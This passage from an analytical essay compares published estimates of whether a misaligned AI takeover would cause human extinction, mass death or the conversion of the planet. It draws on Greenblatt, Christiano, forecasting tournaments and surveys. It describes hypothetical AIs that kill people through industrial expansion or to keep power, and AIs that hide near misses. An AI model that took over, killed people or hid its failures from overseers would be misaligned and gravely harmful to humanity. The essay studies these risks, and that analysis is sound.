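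He also gives a 30% chance of strong concern, meaning that keeping people alive makes up more than a thousandth of the AIs' total motivation. Strong concern would usually overcome the obstacles that slight concern would not, so he lowers the 20% to 15%. That raises the result to 0.85 × 0.85, or 72%, and leaves a 28% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly, so he settles on about 25%, made up of a 15% chance that expansion kills everyone and a 10% chance that it kills a large share of people but not all.

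He then adds two other causes of extinction:

| Cause | Chance of extinction, given takeover |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| The AIs want to kill people, or do something to them that amounts to killing them | 4% |
| Killing people helps the AIs take or keep power | 5% |
| Total | 24%, which he rounds to 25% |

Adding the three risks slightly overstates the total, because it double-counts cases where more than one of them would cause extinction. If the risks are independent, the total is 1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 22%. The difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in his guesses.

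In the 75% of cases where humanity survives, he expects about 35% of people to die, largely because of the takeover itself. The expected share of people who die is therefore

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51, or about half.

### What happens if slight concern is unlikely

A reader who commented on the notes agreed with much of the reasoning but put the chance of slight concern at no more than 10–15%. He gave about 1% to concern left over from training, 1% to trade with people in other branches of history, and 5–10% to trade with aliens. He argued that developers who could make an AI care about people for their own sake would probably have prevented the takeover.

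We can put his estimate into Greenblatt's calculation. Greenblatt thinks that AIs with full power and no motive to spare people would kill everyone, most likely through industrial expansion. His reduction from 28% to 25% implies that about a tenth of AIs don't expand quickly enough to do this. If we keep his other numbers, the results are:

| | Greenblatt, slight concern 85% likely | Slight concern 15% likely | Slight concern 10% likely |
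|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from industrial expansion | 15% | 77% | 81% |
| Extinction from any cause | about 25% | 79% | 83% |
| Expected share of people who die | about 50% | 86% | 89% |

Changing this one guess more than triples the probability of extinction, while the other steps make much less difference. Greenblatt's total is therefore only as reliable as his 85%, for which he gives reasons but no calculation.

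Another reader replied in 2026 that the outcome would probably be close to all or nothing. He gave a 29% chance that AI causes extinction or leaves a tiny fraction of people alive in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. He wrote that this implies about 89% expected deaths given takeover. He didn't show his working, but we get the same number if the 29% and the 8% are all takeovers, the 63% contains none, and the 8% kill half of humanity on average:

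(0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) / (0.29 + 0.08) = 0.33 / 0.37 = 0.89

This rules out a takeover that kills almost nobody, which is one of the main possibilities in dispute. If 10 of the 63 percentage points represented takeovers that left nearly everyone alive, the expected share of people killed in a takeover would fall to 0.33 / 0.47, or 70%.

He expected extremes for several reasons. People who saw that the oceans were going to boil would fight desperately, so the AI would either lose or exterminate them. Human defences also tend to hold until they collapse, as when a pandemic overwhelms hospitals and deaths suddenly rise. He compared the result to fatal airliner accidents, roughly half of which kill everyone on board. These are good reasons to doubt that half of humanity would die slowly and passively, but they apply less strongly to a takeover that disarms people before they know they have a reason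 to fight.

### Christiano's figures

In 2023 Christiano published separate estimates for several outcomes that people often confuse. He put the chance of AI takeover at 22%, which combines a 15% chance that AIs built by humans take over and a 7% chance that those AIs don't but later build smarter ones that do. He also gave a 20% chance that most people die within ten years of AI becoming powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

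His estimates imply a 50% chance that a takeover would kill most people. He gave a 22% chance of takeover and a 20% chance that most people die, but only 11 of those 20 percentage points come from takeover, and 11 / 22 is 50%. The other 9 points come from causes such as a more destructive war during a period of rapid change, so dividing 20 by 22 would give 91%, which is too high. He thought that almost all of the risk of takeover fell within the same ten years, so the two estimates cover similar enough periods to compare.

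He used "most people" to mean more than half, so his figure isn't an estimate of the probability of extinction. He said his probability that most people die was close to the share of people he expected to die, which puts him near Greenblatt's figure of about half.

His largest number was a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future within ten years of powerful AI:

| Part of the 46% | Probability |
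|---|---|
| AI takeover, whether or not people die | 22% |
| Extinction without a takeover | 9% |
| Some other permanent mistake, such as a lasting dystopia | 15% |

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of dangers from AI, lists Christiano's 46% among estimates of extinction risk. It warns that definitions of doom vary, but a reader who took the list at face value would come away with a figure more than double Christiano's estimate of takeover and four times his estimate that a takeover kills most people.

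Christiano asked people to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, since he might say 33% one day and 66% another. He also assumed that people would make realistic efforts to prevent a takeover. He thought that if they made no effort, the 15% chance of a takeover by AIs built by humans would rise to about 50%.

His more recent statements include no percentages. In September 2026, he saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). In Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, he says he expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment, and that most people "could die" if that happens. He still treats losing control and dying as separate events.

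### From near certainty to 2.6%

Yudkowsky and Soares think everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Yudkowsky's probability as over 95%, but International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* says he rejects putting a percentage on it. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Soares says the most likely outcome is that literally everyone dies.

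Their claim assumes that somebody builds the AI, so it can't be compared directly with estimates that allow for a ban. They presumably also think an AI that took over would almost certainly convert the planet, given what they expect it to do with the Earth's energy. The same article quotes Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Nobody would survive to confirm a correct forecast of extinction, but people can test some of the predicted steps towards it, such as AIs exceeding their instructions.

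One reviewer of their book put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%. He multiplied five probabilities, each of which assumes that everything before it has gone wrong:

| Step towards disaster | Probability |
|---|---|
| People build superintelligent agents | 90% |
| Ordinary training leaves them catastrophically misaligned | 30% |
| Better alignment methods also fail | 30% |
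| No near miss persuades people to shut them down | 40% |
| They are able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% |

The product is 2.6%. It is very sensitive to the middle three steps, and raising them to 50%, 50% and 60% would give 11%. It is also hard to estimate a step while properly imagining that everything before it has gone wrong. If two kinds of alignment had already failed, that would suggest that the problem was harder than the reviewer expects and that the AI might be good at hiding its near misses.

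The reviewer uses the 2.6% figure both for extinction and for killing *or* disempowering everyone, which aren't the same. He also quotes the philosopher Will MacAskill, who puts existential risk from AI takeover at 1–40%. Neither estimates how likely a takeover would be to leave people alive.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at over 10%. He gave the figure in a September 2026 post, quoted in Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, in reply to Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned in protest. According to GDN Online, he described the risk from existing models as low and didn't explain how a future AI might kill everyone. His figure therefore doesn't help to determine whether such an AI would kill people for their land or to stay in power.

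Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told the BBC that a 10% chance within a decade didn't seem unreasonable, but that nobody knows how to estimate it. According to Axios, 10% can likewise be shorthand for enormous uncertainty at AI laboratories. Such figures are evidence that informed people are worried, but they don't come from a model that anyone could check.

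### Surveys and tournaments

Forecasting tournaments use more careful definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and included experts and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median expert gave a 12% chance that, by 2100, AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction, defined as reducing the population to below 5,000. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%.

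Both groups thought AI was several times more likely to cause mass death than extinction. But participants disagreed enormously. Among those who put the risk of extinction above zero, the middle 90% of estimates ran from about one in a million to 37%.

The institute asked a different panel about mass deaths in spring 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the question, which was about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a column from that news agency, reports the medians:

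| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Median superforecaster | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

The estimates roughly doubled when forecasters assumed rapid AI progress. The experts' figure for 2100 is less than half of the 12% from the tournament, but different people answered, so this doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The causes they suggested included engineered diseases, autonomous weapons and nuclear escalation, so many of the deaths they had in mind might not involve a takeover.

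The Forecasting Research Institute also brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The definition covered extinction, a population that stays below a million, or a world economy that stays below $1 trillion a year for a million years. It wouldn't cover a takeover in which an AI built over the whole Earth and kept ten million people in shelters, provided the AI's output counted as part of the world economy.

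Surveys usually combine extinction with disempowerment. In the best-known one, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes one of the survey's questions, which was about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so a minority of high estimates raised the mean substantially. A researcher who thought extinction almost impossible and disempowerment quite likely could give the same answer as one who thought the reverse.

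The survey's questions about extinction also covered disempowerment, but people often leave that out when they repeat the result. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), a researcher describes the survey's median view as roughly a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". The median also varied with the wording of the question.

The estimates also depend on who answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the organisers invited about 20,000 researchers, so only about one in seven replied. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part because he thought many questions assumed the perspective of people worried about existential risk. By contrast, people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on existential risk gave a mean of 50.5% to a similar question.

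More recent surveys haven't separated the two outcomes either. In a February 2026 survey of people due to attend a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety, 59 respondents gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. One respondent added that extinction alone was below 10%. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet also combined the outcomes, under a different definition, when it surveyed 50 Nordic researchers and experts. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematicians put the risk before 2050 at 60–80%, while others thought it low or impossible to estimate.

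Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* describes an October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers. More than four in ten gave an AI catastrophe this century at least a 10% chance, but the largest group saw misuse by people as the main danger over the next ten years.

### Estimates from past events

Some forecasters start from a reference class, a set of past events that resemble the one they want to predict. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a rough exercise from 2023, Zach Freitas-Groff collected several reference classes for superhuman AI. Depending on how he combined them, he estimated the chance that superhuman AI causes extinction by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages of 0.03–4%. He estimated the share of humanity's current resources that it controls at 5–60%, with averages of 16–26%.

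He concluded that AI is likely to control much more than the odds of extinction would suggest. But an AI with a fifth of the world's resources might have no power over the rest, so a 20% share of resources isn't the same as a 20% chance of takeover.

The gap between control and extinction also depends on the reference class:

| Reference class | Extinction | Control or transformation |
|---|---|---|
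| A much more intelligent species appears | 6.7% of other species | 6.0% of their resources |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% chance for a threatening invention | 13.7% chance that a major invention transforms society |
| Governments and companies | No estimate | 20% of resources |
| Current AI systems | 0.07% chance | 30.5% of the economy |

The rise of an intelligent species is the closest match to a misaligned AI taking over, and its row is the only one without a large gap. The other high figures for control come from things that people made and mostly still run. Freitas-Groff points out that AI looks more worrying the more one relies on what humans did to animals.

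The estimate for inventions depends heavily on what he assumed before looking at the data, because no invention has yet killed everyone. Under that assumption, if n threatening inventions have caused no extinctions, the probability that the next one will is 0.5 / (n + 1). Seven such inventions would give about 6%, and 81 would give 0.6%, so the estimate also depends on which inventions one counts.

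A commenter on *AI might kill everyone* used mammal species as the reference class. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which gives a risk of extinction of about 1 in 100,000 per decade. He lowered this to 1 in 10 million because he thought humans were much more resilient than other mammals. Hubinger's estimate per decade is at least a million times higher. But no mammal in that record had to deal with anything more intelligent than a human, so we can learn little from it about a misaligned superintelligence.

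### Why an average would be misleading

If we take the midpoint of each range, the 11 estimates in *The AI Risk Spectrum* have a mean of about 41% and a median of 20%. Because the list combines extinction with other disasters, neither figure is the probability of a particular event. Most of the people on the list are there because they are famous for their views on AI.

The estimates that are specific enough to compare still have different conditions and deadlines:

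| Estimate | Condition or deadline | Takeover | Mass death | Extinction | Planetary conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Given takeover, extinction within 300 years | Assumed | About half of people expected to die | 25% | No estimate |
| Christiano, 2023 | Within about 10 years of powerful AI | 22% | 20% that most people die, 11% through takeover | No total given | No estimate |
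| Reply to Greenblatt, 2026 | No deadline | About 37%, implied | 8% that AI kills 1–99% of people | 29%, including cases with a few survivors | No estimate |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Within 10 years | No estimate | No estimate | Over 10% | No estimate |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | By 2100 | No estimate | 12% | 3% | No estimate |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | By 2100 | No estimate | 2.13% | 0.38% | No estimate |
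| Panel experts, 2026 | By 2100 | No estimate | 5% | No estimate | No estimate |
| Panel superforecasters, 2026 | By 2100 | No estimate | 2.4% | No estimate | No estimate |

Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction isn't directly comparable to Hubinger's 10%, because it applies only after a takeover. Multiplying it by Christiano's 22% chance of takeover gives a 5.5% chance of extinction through takeover. That figure mixes two people's assumptions, but it refers to a single event, unlike the average of 25% and 10%.

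The last column is empty because none of these forecasters estimated the chance of planetary conversion. We can only get a rough range, from Greenblatt's numbers. In about 25% of takeovers, industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, and industry on that scale would probably destroy the natural environment too. In perhaps 10%, the AIs don't expand quickly, but this figure is the difference between two rounded numbers and could easily be 5% or 20%. In the remaining 65%, the AIs expand but most people survive the expansion. Greenblatt doesn't estimate how often the AIs leave the planet alone in these cases.

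His figures are therefore compatible with a probability of about 25% to 90% that an AI would convert the Earth if it took over. The probability would exceed 50% if about two in five of the AIs in that 65% kept people alive but built over the planet.
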